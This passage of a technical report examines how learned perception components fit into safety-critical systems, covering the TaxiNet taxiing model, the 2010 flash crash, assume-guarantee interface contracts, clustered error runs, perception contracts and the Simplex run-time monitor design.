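Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with these percentages and a similar table for position. At each step, their model draws a random reading using the percentages for the aircraft's true band, the controller reacts to the reading, and the aircraft moves to a new band. A program can then calculate the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the center line.

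The published percentages show how one misreading leads to the next. An aircraft in the central band and pointing straight has a 27 percent chance of an unnecessary right turn, mostly because the network often reads "straight" as "left". The turn takes it into the next band, heading right, where it has a 20 percent chance of continuing straight into the outermost band. From there it has a 17 percent chance of continuing straight again and leaving the taxiway. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives about 0.9 percent for this three-step path. Over ten steps, counting every path, the model gives the aircraft about an 8 percent chance of leaving the taxiway and about a 10 percent chance of turning too far.

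Neither figure could have been guessed from the accuracy scores. Ten steps end in disaster less often than the network's 30 percent error rate on heading might suggest, because the controller usually gets another chance to correct the aircraft and the network almost never confuses the two sides of the taxiway. It did so in 8 of the 7,024 images taken outside the central band.

The model is also optimistic because it draws a new error at every step, while a real network, like the train's obstacle detector, tends to repeat a mistake on similar images. If the heading reading stuck at "left" while the position readings were all correct, the modeled aircraft would leave the taxiway on the third step. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume representative images and unchanging conditions. Their modeled aircraft also moves a whole band at a time, so the percentages describe the simplified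 model, not the risk to a real Boeing aircraft.

They tried to add confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could calculate them for only about four steps within a two-hour limit. They also lowered the failure probabilities with a run-time guard. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applied another kind of run-time protection to a simulated taxiway.

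Later work mostly tries to loosen the assumptions. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, object that guarantees of this sort depend on rigid conditions, such as a fixed limit on the errors or a single known distribution. They propose a method that checks the model of the sensor against data as part of the same analysis, but they have tried it only on an artificial example and a standard toy problem. (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the other end and derives what the rest of the system needs from the network.)

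Another approach trains a second network to generate the images that the camera would take, so that researchers can follow the loop from one image to the next. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that earlier researchers divided an aircraft's possible starting states on a taxiway into 128 × 128 cells and checked each cell with generated images. The 2026 paper uses a new image generator and compares its taxiing images with held-out real ones, but applies its own safety proof only to an emergency-braking problem. Such a proof applies to a real camera only to the extent that the generated images resemble real ones, including in the unusual conditions where the perception network is most likely to fail.

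### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Markets contain closed loops too, because a large trader's orders change the prices and volumes that the trader's own software uses. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1,000 points within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterward. The official explanation centers on a simple hand-written rule, and nobody has established that a learned component caused the crash.

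*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes an account by the staff of two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when markets were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Press reports widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed (Rooney 2010, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*). Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order.

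The rule makes sense if high volume means that there are many willing buyers. But the program's own sales were part of the volume, and so were any later trades in which the first buyers passed the contracts on. Suppose other people's business produces a steady volume of *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades in total, counting the sale itself and the resales. The volume *V* then changes from one minute to the next according to

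*V*ₜ₊₁ = *B* + 0.09*m* *V*ₜ

With no resales (*m* = 1), the volume settles at about 1.1 times *B*. With *m* = 5, it settles at 1.8 times *B*. If *m* is more than 1/0.09, or about 11, the volume never settles, and the program sells faster every minute until the order runs out or something stops the trading.

Nobody can determine the true value of *m* from the published figures, but contracts certainly changed hands repeatedly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. High-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the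 number at the start of the day. The program was still using trading volume to guide its selling, although few of the buyers that volume was supposed to indicate remained.

The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and most had recovered by 3:08.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, disputed the importance of the order. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that more than half of the order was filled while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a customer's orders, but its figures are consistent with those of the regulators, who estimated that the seller had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

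The 5 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A program that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume will account for only 4.5 percent of the present minute's if volume has doubled, so the rule would produce a low share in a rush of trading. The timing supports CME Group's case better. The program sold 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes and the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven, about twice as fast, while the market recovered. Its selling speed alone therefore cannot explain the fall, and the number of available buyers mattered at least as much.

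Menkveld (2017) offers a reason buyers were scarce. Some traders normally buy in a market where someone is selling heavily and quickly resell in other markets, which connects the seller to buyers everywhere. If these traders stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in one market. Menkveld thinks this happened during the crash, though the abstract of *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* calls the evidence "suggestive". The explanation is compatible with the regulators' account, since a program that ignores prices does more damage when it can reach fewer buyers.

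US authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he did not intend to execute. In a draft paper, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every order in the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond, and considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation that a large, clumsy order hit an already strained market. They also found that reports of some share trades were increasingly delayed, by up to 90 seconds, but could not tell whether the delay helped drive buyers away or only resulted from the rush of trading.

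Aldrich and colleagues caution that nobody can rerun the afternoon's trading or inspect the other traders' programs. Kirilenko and colleagues' findings don't give the regulators fully independent support, because the official report drew on an early version of their paper. The order was probably an important contributor, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have caused a crash on a calmer day.

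The selling rule had a clear flaw, though how much of the blame it deserves is less clear. If its programmers had tested it on recorded data from an earlier day, it would have sold a steady 9 percent of the volume and passed, because recorded volume does not rise when a program adds orders.

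## Writing the specification for the interface

The selling rule of May 2010 depended on an unwritten assumption about what high trading volume meant. Contract theory, a branch of computer science, provides methods for writing down such assumptions and comparing them with the guarantees of other components.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Carmakers and aircraft makers assemble their products from parts that separate suppliers design. With such industries in mind, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define a contract as a pair (*A*, *G*), an assumption and a guarantee. Each is a set of runs. A run is a complete history of every value that crosses the interface, so a set of runs can express conditions on order and timing as well as on single values. If *M* is the set of runs that a real component allows, the component satisfies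 the contract when

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

Under the contract, the component must behave as guaranteed whenever its surroundings behave as assumed. If they don't, it can do anything without breaking the contract.

A replacement part may assume no more than the old one and must guarantee no less. In symbols, a part with contract (*A*′, *G*′) can replace one with (*A*, *G*) if *A*′ ⊇ *A* and *G*′ ⊆ *G*. The inclusion signs point in opposite directions because a weaker assumption allows more runs and a stronger guarantee allows fewer.

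The camera in the train example breaks this rule twice. It needs enough light, while the old light-beam sensor worked in the dark. It also flags an obstacle in 70 percent of images, while the old sensor gave an unbroken signal for as long as something blocked the beam. The camera covers far more of the track, but this doesn't make up for the violations, because the braking program depends on everything the old sensor guaranteed.

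When parts exchange values, the matching rule is that the sender's guarantee must imply the receiver's assumption, so that the receiver can handle every run the guarantee allows. Benveniste and colleagues require this in both directions, so that each part is a valid environment for the other.

Checking both directions can reveal two guarantees that depend on each other. Suppose a camera gives accurate positions as long as the car stays within a meter of the lane's center, and a steering controller keeps the car within a meter as long as the positions are accurate. Each guarantee seems to supply the other's assumption. But if the car is far off center and the positions are wrong, neither component has broken its contract, because both assumptions have failed. This pair fails Benveniste and colleagues' condition. Engineers can repair it by requiring the car to start near the center and by specifying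 the order in which the guarantees apply. Accurate positions in one frame then keep the car near the center until the next frame, so the next frame's positions are also accurate.

A supplier can also write a contract that is valid but useless. A camera maker who assumes perfect visibility at all times can guarantee anything. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) calls a contract compatible if some real surroundings could meet its assumption, and consistent if some component could keep its guarantee. It also describes an operation called the quotient, which *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) develops further. Given what the whole system must achieve and the contract of an existing part, the quotient gives the least demanding contract that the missing part could have. This suits a railway that will not rewrite its braking program, because it turns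 the program's fixed behavior into requirements for the detector.

According to the 2018 book, industrial partners in a European project found that contracts substantially improved their requirements. This is encouraging, but it is not independent evidence because the project also developed the method.

A single bad run breaks an ordinary contract, so almost any useful guarantee about a learned component would be false. *Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design* (Gössler, Xu and Girault, 2010) allows probabilities in a contract, partly to describe components that engineers can observe only from the outside. The difficulty is then choosing a probability that the receiver depends on.

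### Errors that come in runs

Suppose an older steering controller can keep a car in its lane through four consecutive frames with position errors above 1.5 meters, but may not after five. A new camera network sends 10 positions a second, and its supplier guarantees that the error exceeds 1.5 meters in no more than 0.1 percent of frames. The network just meets this limit, with 36 bad frames among the 36,000 in an hour.

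If bad frames were independent of each other, five in a row would almost never happen. But glare or a wet road can last for many frames, so bad frames tend to come together. Let *r* be the probability that another bad frame follows a bad one. Runs of bad frames then begin 36(1 − *r*) times an hour, and a fraction *r*⁴ of them reach five frames, so the number of long runs per hour is

36(1 − *r*)*r*⁴

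With *r* = 0.9 this gives 36 × 0.1 × 0.656, or about 2.4 an hour.

| Chance that another bad frame follows | Runs per hour | Average length of a run | Runs of five or more frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 36 | 1 frame | One in about 3 million years |
| 10% | 32 | 1.1 frames | One in about 300 hours |
| 50% | 18 | 2 frames | 1.1 an hour |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 frames | 2.4 an hour |
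| 99% | 0.36 | 100 frames | One in about 3 hours |

Every network in this table has the same error rate and meets the supplier's guarantee. The bottom row has fewer long runs than the two above it, but its runs last ten seconds on average, so the specification would need to limit both how often long runs occur and how long they last. Testing on shuffled images would not reveal these differences, because shuffling destroys the order of the frames.

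The supplier's guarantee fails the matching rule, since it allows runs of five and the controller's assumption does not. The obvious repair is to guarantee that no more than four frames in a row will be bad. That still allows four bad frames, one good one and four more bad ones, and whoever measured the controller's tolerance probably didn't try that pattern. A stronger guarantee would be:

> In any ten consecutive frames, at most four are missing or wrong by more than 1.5 meters.

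This excludes runs of five bad frames, because all five would fall in one group of ten. It also covers frames that never arrive.

Nobody can promise that a learned component will never break such a limit, so the guarantee also needs a rate, such as fewer than one violation in 10,000 hours under stated operating conditions. The rate should depend on how dangerous a violation is, not on what the network achieves. This network produces 2.4 long runs an hour, more than 20,000 times the rate in that example. If bad frames kept clustering in the same way, the supplier would have to cut them to roughly one in 24 million to meet it. Adding a different kind of sensor, or changing the controller so that it tolerates longer runs, would probably be cheaper.

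To be 95 percent confident that a network meets the limit, engineers would need 30,000 hours without a violation, by the same rule that gave the upper limit for the FAA's 180 reroutes. A hundred test cars could do this in 300 hours each, provided they didn't all drive the same roads in the same weather.

The specification should give the limit in seconds as well as frames, because whether the car leaves its lane depends on how much time passes. Four frames last 0.4 seconds at 10 frames a second, but 0.8 seconds if somebody later halves the frame rate to save computing power.

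### What the specification must state

Most of the failures in earlier sections involved information that one side of the interface had and the other needed. The table lists seven kinds of information that an interface specification should contain, with invented example entries for the camera and the steering controller.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning and units | Distance in meters from the lane's center to the middle of the front axle, positive to the right |
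| Error size and correlation | At most 4 of any 10 consecutive readings (one second) missing or wrong by more than 1.5 m, with under one violation in 10,000 hours |
| Age and rate | 10 readings a second, each with the time of the photograph, none more than 0.15 seconds old on arrival |
| Operating conditions | Paved roads with painted lanes, in daylight, below 80 km/h, with no snow on the road |
| Behavior when unsure | Send the code for "no position", never zero and never the last value again |
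| Authority | The controller may refuse any reading, and the driver's hands on the wheel override the controller |
| After retraining | New version number, full repeat of the run-length test, and approval by the steering team before release |

Each entry is specific enough for a reviewer to check for errors, unlike a vague entry such as "Position, accurate to industry standards."

The error entry needs the most thought because its contents depend on the receiver. For a grid operator, it would include how far ahead the forecast extends, which ERCOT and its market monitor disagreed about. For an air defense crew, it would include the assumed ratio of friendly to hostile tracks.

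The retraining entry applies the replacement rule to each new version of the network. Suppose an update halves the share of bad frames from 0.1 to 0.05 percent but raises the chance that a bad frame is followed by another from 50 to 90 percent. Long runs of bad frames would become slightly more frequent, rising from 1.1 to 1.2 an hour, yet the update would pass a release test that compared only average accuracy.

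Interviews suggest that teams often fail to pass on even basic facts. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 20 practitioners for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They asked for cases in which someone made a wrong assumption about part of a system and sharing information would have prevented the problem. Two researchers independently judged each passage of the transcripts, and a third settled disagreements. They found 140 mismatches, which they traced to 232 instances of missing information.

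| What the missing information was about | Share of instances |
|---|---|
| The trained model | 36% |
| The computers and monitoring in operation | 16% |
| The model's task and purpose | 15% |
| Raw data | 10% |
| The development environment | 9% |
| Data the model receives in operation | 8% |
| Training data | 6% |

Data scientists hand the trained model to software engineers. The most common gaps in this handoff were missing test cases and missing descriptions of the model's interface, each making up 17 percent of the category. Missing information about the model's limitations and about how to interpret its output each made up another 14 percent. Some engineers received test data but found it unsuitable, because it contained no faulty or unfamiliar inputs and gave exact answers where a learned component needs an acceptable range.

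Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 31 people, 15 of whom they had already interviewed, about which information mattered most. All 16 data scientists rated the model's evaluation scores important or very important, compared with 8 of the 10 software engineers. All 10 engineers said the same of test cases, limitations and how to interpret the output, but only half thought it important to know which version of the training data a model came from. That surprised the researchers, and it is worrying for anyone who has to work out why a retrained model behaves differently.

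The study does not show how common such mismatches are. The interviewees were the researchers' own contacts, most were data scientists, and the selection rules excluded any problem that sharing information could not have solved. The study records what practitioners noticed, which may not be what matters most for safety. None of its 34 subcategories deals specifically with consecutive errors or with who has authority to act.

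The researchers planned to turn the categories into descriptors, files that a program can read and compare. They would then express a mismatch as a formula, such as one stating that a model needs more memory than is available. Another check would compare the distribution of the training data with that of incoming data and warn when they differ.

### Recovering an older system's assumptions

A team that attaches a learned component to an older system usually has to write only one of the two contracts from scratch. It has to reconstruct the other, which has been in force for years but was never written down.

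The code is the natural place to start, because every fixed number, time limit, default value and discarded input is a clue to what must be true of the input for that line to be right. The half-second wait in the braking program, for example, is right if real obstacles give an unbroken signal and birds don't. The code contains only the number, though the change history may mention the birds.

An older system's existing tests show what its designers expected. If no test contains a flickering signal, the designers probably never thought of one. Engineers can run new tests to measure what nobody recorded. To find the steering controller's tolerance for bad frames, for example, they could feed it one, then two, then three, with errors to either side, on straights and bends and at top speed, and record the worst case. They can do this even if the system's designers have retired.

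Operators know about undocumented habits, such as which alarm they ignore or what they restart on Mondays. They also know what the system encounters in practice, as Uber's operators knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Asking them "What would surprise you?" is likely to get better answers than asking for a list of assumptions, because people seldom notice an assumption that has always held.

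Hazard analysis works backward from a harm to the conditions that would allow it. In *Requirements and Risks II*, a lecture from a university course on machine learning, Kang separates the requirement for a lane-keeping system from its specification and environment assumptions. The requirement is that the car stays in its lane. The specification is that the detector finds the lane markings and the controller steers correctly. The environment assumptions are that the sensors are accurate, the driver responds to warnings and the steering wheel works. A fault tree starts from the broken requirement and branches back through each part of the specification or environment that could have failed. The analyst looks for the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident, then tries to increase the number of failures required, for instance by adding an infrared sensor so that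 two sensors have to fail instead of one.

Kang warns that a complete fault tree is generally impossible, and a second sensor helps less if both sensors feed networks that make the same mistakes. A fault tree is also designed to find things that break, but a handoff can fail without anything breaking.

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for that situation. It has four steps.

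1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what commands what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. The command could be missing, harmful in itself, badly timed, or of the wrong duration.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, including cases in which every part works as designed.

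For the train, the loss is an injury, the hazard is a train moving toward an obstacle it can no longer avoid, and the command to examine is "brake".

| How braking could be unsafe | How it could happen | Unwritten assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The detector flags the tree in most images but never for half a second without a break | A real obstacle gives an unbroken signal |
| Harmful | A reflection lasts two seconds, and the train stops in a smoke-filled tunnel | False signals last less than half a second |
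| Too late | The detector needs a full second to process an image | The signal arrives almost as soon as the obstacle appears |
| Stopped too soon | The tree drops below the camera's view as the train approaches, and the brakes release | The signal lasts until the obstacle has gone |

All four assumptions were true of the light beam. An analyst could find them without reading the braking program, but would need its code to confirm that the limit is half a second.

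Some methods also set numerical requirements. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines a structured hazard study with fault trees to derive a requirement for a vehicle's image classifier from a safety target for the whole vehicle. It expresses the classifier's reliability as the probability of a mistake on a random input, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in operation. This weighting improves on a plain test score, but the probability per input is the same in every row of the table of runs, so a steering controller would also need a limit on runs.

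Engineers have also recovered requirements from an existing system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes how researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that catches space debris. They used a restricted form of English with precise rules about time, then checked the requirements by mathematical proof and by monitoring the running system. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had inserted on purpose. The physical hardware could not meet some requirements that the system had seemed to meet in simulation. A specification recovered only from a simulator may therefore describe the simulator's behavior rather than the hardware's.

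### Perception contracts

Most of this work treats the learned component as something that engineers must describe from the outside. A perception contract does this for a component that estimates a position or distance from images. For each true state of the vehicle, it gives the set of readings that the component might produce. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires that the real component's readings fall inside the set (conformance) and that the vehicle stay safe whichever reading in the set it receives (correctness). A larger set makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

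They learn the set from data. One fitted curve gives the typical reading for each true position, and another gives a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the readings. The number of samples they need is

*n* = −ln δ / (2ε²)

where ε is the permitted gap between measured and true conformance and δ is the chance that the gap is larger. For a gap of 1 percent and a chance of 0.1 percent, that is about 34,500 samples.

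If the proof of safety fails, the program divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and tries again. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample. This produces a list of operating conditions, so nobody has to guess them in advance.

Li and colleagues tried this in a simulator on the camera software of an experimental landing system, varying the daylight and sun angle. After 12 rounds they had a set of lighting conditions with a safety proof and 92.4 percent conformance. All 30 simulated landings under those conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 outside them were unsafe. An engineer would probably have drawn the boundary differently, because sun angles that made the runway too bright for the software in nearly normal daylight helped it in dimmer light. For a racing drone that flies through gates, conformance was only 72.4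 percent. All 20 flights inside the permitted conditions were safe, compared with 1 of 20 outside.

The proof applies only to a component that always conforms to the contract, which this one does not. During the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 readings fell outside the contract, or roughly 14 per landing. The landings may have succeeded because these readings were small or scattered, but conformance is the share of readings within the contract and does not measure whether violations occur in runs. Thirty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on operating conditions matching those of the samples.

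To use a contract while driving, a controller needs it backward, since it knows the reading and not the true position. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes contracts that turn a reading into a range for its error, so that the next component can allow for it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the idea to protect a controller without altering it:

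1. From the camera's reading, work out a set of positions that the car might really be in.
2. Pick the most dangerous of them, such as the one closest to the car ahead.
3. Give the controller that position instead of the camera's.

They tested this in a driving simulator with three roads, six kinds of weather and three existing controllers, for 54 combinations. Every drive was safe when the controllers had perfect positions. With the camera alone, the 9 drives in clear weather were safe, but all 45 in fog and rain ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 drives safe and only 2.8 percent longer on average. In the other 12, the true position was sometimes missing from the set, so the proof of safety did not apply. On test data, the set contained the true position 91.2 percent of the time.

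The published results also differ by controller. The same camera and contract rescued all 15 bad-weather drives with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 failures across the three controllers to gaps in the contract, but how much a gap matters evidently depends on the system that receives the reading. A conformance figure therefore doesn't measure safety unless it specifies the receiving system.

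The method also requires that the possible positions can be ranked by danger, so that any action that is safe in the worst position is safe in the others. Braking for a car ahead fits this well. Steering is harder, because if the vehicle being steered might be near either edge of its lane, no single direction is safe in both positions.

### Contracts that a program can check

Perception contracts describe one component in great detail, while several proposals from 2026 describe many components in less detail so that a program can compare the descriptions before anyone connects the components. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot modules, using a contract with six parts: message types, behavior, the hardware and other resources a module needs, permissions, recovery from failure, and version.

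A hypothetical upgrade shows why message types are not enough. A grasping module gets a new learned planner, and its inputs keep the same format. However, the new planner needs a graphics processor, and after a failed grasp it tries a different grip, whereas the old version repeated the same grip with more force. A schema check passes the upgrade. The replacement rule rejects it because the new module requires more of its hardware and no longer guarantees behavior that the recovery software relied on.

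Qin and colleagues tested the idea on integration bugs that other people had documented in ROS, a widely used set of software for robots. They finalized their checking program first, which kept them from adjusting it to the known answers. They then reconstructed each module's contract from its published interface and ran the check.

| Collection of bugs | Predicted by contracts | Best simpler check |
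|---|---|---|
| 32 bugs from the ROBUST collection | 10 (31%) | At most 19% |
| 16 bugs in ROS 2 | 10 (62%) | At most 19% |

The contracts raised no false alarms on combinations known to work. Other reviewers, who had not seen the bug reports, then checked each success using the published files, and Qin and colleagues downgraded three of their own cases as a result. The samples are small, so the true rates could plausibly be 18 to 49 percent for the first and 39 to 82 percent for the second. Across both ranges, the result is a useful improvement but leaves many integration bugs undetected.

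The gains came mainly from the resource part, which covers conflicts such as two modules both claiming sole control of the same motor, and from recorded changes between versions. The behavior part, where a limit on consecutive errors would belong, added little to the checks that ROS 2 already makes. Qin and colleagues had no documented bugs for testing permissions or recovery. The results support machine-checkable contracts for hardware and versions, but not yet for the statistical guarantees that a learned component needs.

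A learned component can also do the checking. *A Multi-Viewpoint Modeling Framework for Digital Twin Integration and Reuse* (2026) compares how well fixed rules and language models find mismatches in descriptions of digital twins, which are simulations that engineers keep in step with a real machine. The collection contained 29 true mismatches and 348 true matches. All the methods caught most of the mismatches, but the language models raised fewer false alarms than the rules. Fewer false alarms matter when good connections outnumber bad ones by 12 to 1, because engineers soon stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. However, the result applies only where the descriptions contain enough information, and many older systems have no such description.

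Monitoring the data is a poor substitute for a written description. *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (2026) tests a program for finding faults in how commands reach a machine, such as swapped axes or a reversed sign. The program detects and locates several kinds of fault well. But when every command is off by the same fixed distance, it raises an alarm only about 3 percent of the time, even though it can pick the right explanation from seven candidates in about 73 percent of cases. This kind of fault can occur when one side measures from the front axle and the other from the rear, because the values still look normal. A sentence in the "meaning and units" field stating where to measure from prevents the error and takes less work than building a detector.

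The program also tends to mislabel faults that are not on its list of possible faults. When the researchers left reversed signs off the list, it labeled 65 percent of the reversed-sign cases as swapped axes.

### Can anyone specify a learned task?

The main objection to this approach is that engineers use machine learning for tasks they cannot specify. The National Academies committee observes that nobody knows how to specify formally that an image contains a car. If someone could define "car" in terms of pixels, an ordinary program could detect one. Mathematical proofs for large networks cover only narrow properties, so engineers have to rely on testing, and tests miss whatever is missing from the data they are drawn from.

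The objection holds for the function but mostly not for the interface. The steering controller needs a position that is rarely wrong by more than 1.5 meters for half a second, and engineers can specify this without describing pixels or what a lane looks like. They can derive the requirement from the car's speed, the lane width and the controller's code, then test it against accurate satellite positioning. Researchers who worked on TaxiNet derived such requirements from the rest of the system without looking inside the network. The perception contracts above likewise state limits that tests can confirm or refute, even for networks that nobody can fully explain.

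The reply is strongest when the output is a physical quantity that another instrument can measure, and weaker when the receiver's requirement depends on a category. A car should brake for a child but not for a plastic bag, so engineers who specify "no obstacle ahead" must still decide what counts as an obstacle. They can avoid some of this problem by stating the requirement in physical terms, such as anything taller than 20 centimeters that does not move with the wind. A hostile aircraft cannot be defined this way because hostility depends partly on intent, so a specification can do little more than state error rates on agreed examples.

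Unforeseen conditions are a more serious limit, because a contract guarantees nothing when its assumption fails, and in an open world that failure has to be detected. The National Academies committee points out that systems often rely on learned components to tell whether they are within their operating conditions, and that those components also make mistakes. Suppose a car spends 1 percent of its time outside the stated conditions, and its detector flags 95 percent of that time. In every 1,000 hours, the car then drives for half an hour with no guarantee in force and no warning. A promise of fewer than one violation in 10,000 hours within the stated conditions would still be true, but it would leave out most of the danger.

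Detecting unfamiliar objects is not enough, because a network learns only the features that its training task needed. If a new kind of vehicle differs from the familiar ones in some other way, the network may not detect the difference. Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that a specification is correct only under assumed conditions, so it depends on someone having anticipated how people will use the system. They are also skeptical of documentation that teams produce as a ritual, without asking whether it makes anyone safer, and that criticism would apply to a seven-row table that nobody tests.

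Parts can also meet their contracts and still cause harm together. Benveniste and colleagues prove that parts which satisfy their own contracts also satisfy the combined one, but the proof covers only the values in the contracts, and the combined guarantee may not be enough to keep people safe. In the San Francisco power cut, a contract between one Waymo car and its remote helpers could have been perfect and still not have covered hundreds of other cars requesting help at the same moment. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequency, which someone specifying either braking system alone would have had no reason to mention.

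Engineers can add the number of simultaneous requests or the radio frequency to the interface contract once they know it matters. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps them find such factors earlier because it starts from the whole system, but it still depends on someone including the other cars in the system diagram.

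## Checks at the boundary and the rules that require them

A learned component can send an output that violates even a complete specification. The system therefore needs a run-time monitor, a program that checks inputs or outputs during operation, and a fallback, the simpler behavior that the system adopts when a check fails.

### The Simplex design

The best-known way to combine these parts is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later account by Sha, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but can't prove anything about the fast one. The fast program can reorder the items in the list but can't add, delete or change any, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts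 the list. The answer is always right and usually quick, even if the fast program contains mistakes.

A steering command has no such test, because nobody can tell in a fraction of a second whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether a simpler controller could still recover after the command takes effect.

1. The complex controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes a command.
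2. The monitor predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If that state lies inside the recovery region, the command goes through. The recovery region contains every state from which the trusted controller can bring the system back without crossing a safety limit on the way.
4. If the state lies outside the region, the switching rule ignores the command and gives control to the trusted controller.
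5. The complex controller gets control back once the system is well inside the region again.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has no learned component in this role. Its normal flight controller is new and complicated. Its secondary controller uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

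An older system can therefore be the trusted component rather than the one that receives doubtful inputs. For example, a grid operator testing a neural network for dispatch already has a conventional solver. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the complex one does. A fallback that can only stop the system is enough if stopping is safe.

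Sha lists three things engineers still have to prove: that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the engineers have allowed for.

### When the switch has to happen

A monitor that waits until the system reaches the safety limit acts too late. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's seminar slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares this to braking just before a car hits a wall. How early the monitor must act depends on how far the system travels before the fallback finishes.

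Take an aircraft that taxis at speed *v* with its nose pointing at an angle θ away from the center line. The fallback brakes to a halt with deceleration *a*. Before the brakes act, a time τ passes, which is the sum of the wait for the next check, the detection delay and the switching time. The aircraft covers *v*τ in that time and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, and the sideways part of this distance is

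sin θ × (*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*))

If the pavement ends a distance *L* from the center line, and the monitor's position estimate can be wrong by *e*, the switch has to occur by the time the measured offset reaches

*L* − *e* − sin θ × (*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*))

The table uses invented figures: *L* = 8 meters, *e* = 1 meter, *a* = 2 meters per second squared, and τ = 1 second (0.2 seconds for the next check, 0.3 for detection and 0.5 for the brakes).

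| Speed | Angle away from the line | Sideways drift before stopping | Latest offset for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10° | 6.1 m | 0.9 m |
| 5 m/s | 10° | 2.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 10 m/s | 15° | 9.1 m | None is safe |
| 5 m/s | 15° | 2.9 m | 4.1 m |

The network keeps control during the delay and may turn the aircraft further outward, so an engineer has to use the worst angle the aircraft could reach rather than its current one. At 10 meters a second and 15 degrees, the fallback cannot guarantee a stop on the pavement even from the center line. Halving the speed would make that guarantee possible, but halving the delay would not be enough.

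Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system around a small neural network that balanced a pendulum upright. They calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recovery region. A conventional controller took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back only when it fell to 0.1, because a single threshold could have made the two controllers alternate rapidly. After a hard push, the pendulum drifted toward the edge of the region under the network's control, and the conventional controller brought it back.

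The monitor built by Nesti and colleagues checked the pendulum's present state, not its predicted one. They acknowledge that one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. They accepted this risk because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the failure never happened in their experiments. A full control cycle, including the network, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, and the deadline was 4 milliseconds. The monitor therefore also checked that the network's messages were fresh, so a late message could trigger the fallback just as a dangerous state could.

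### Tests on aircraft

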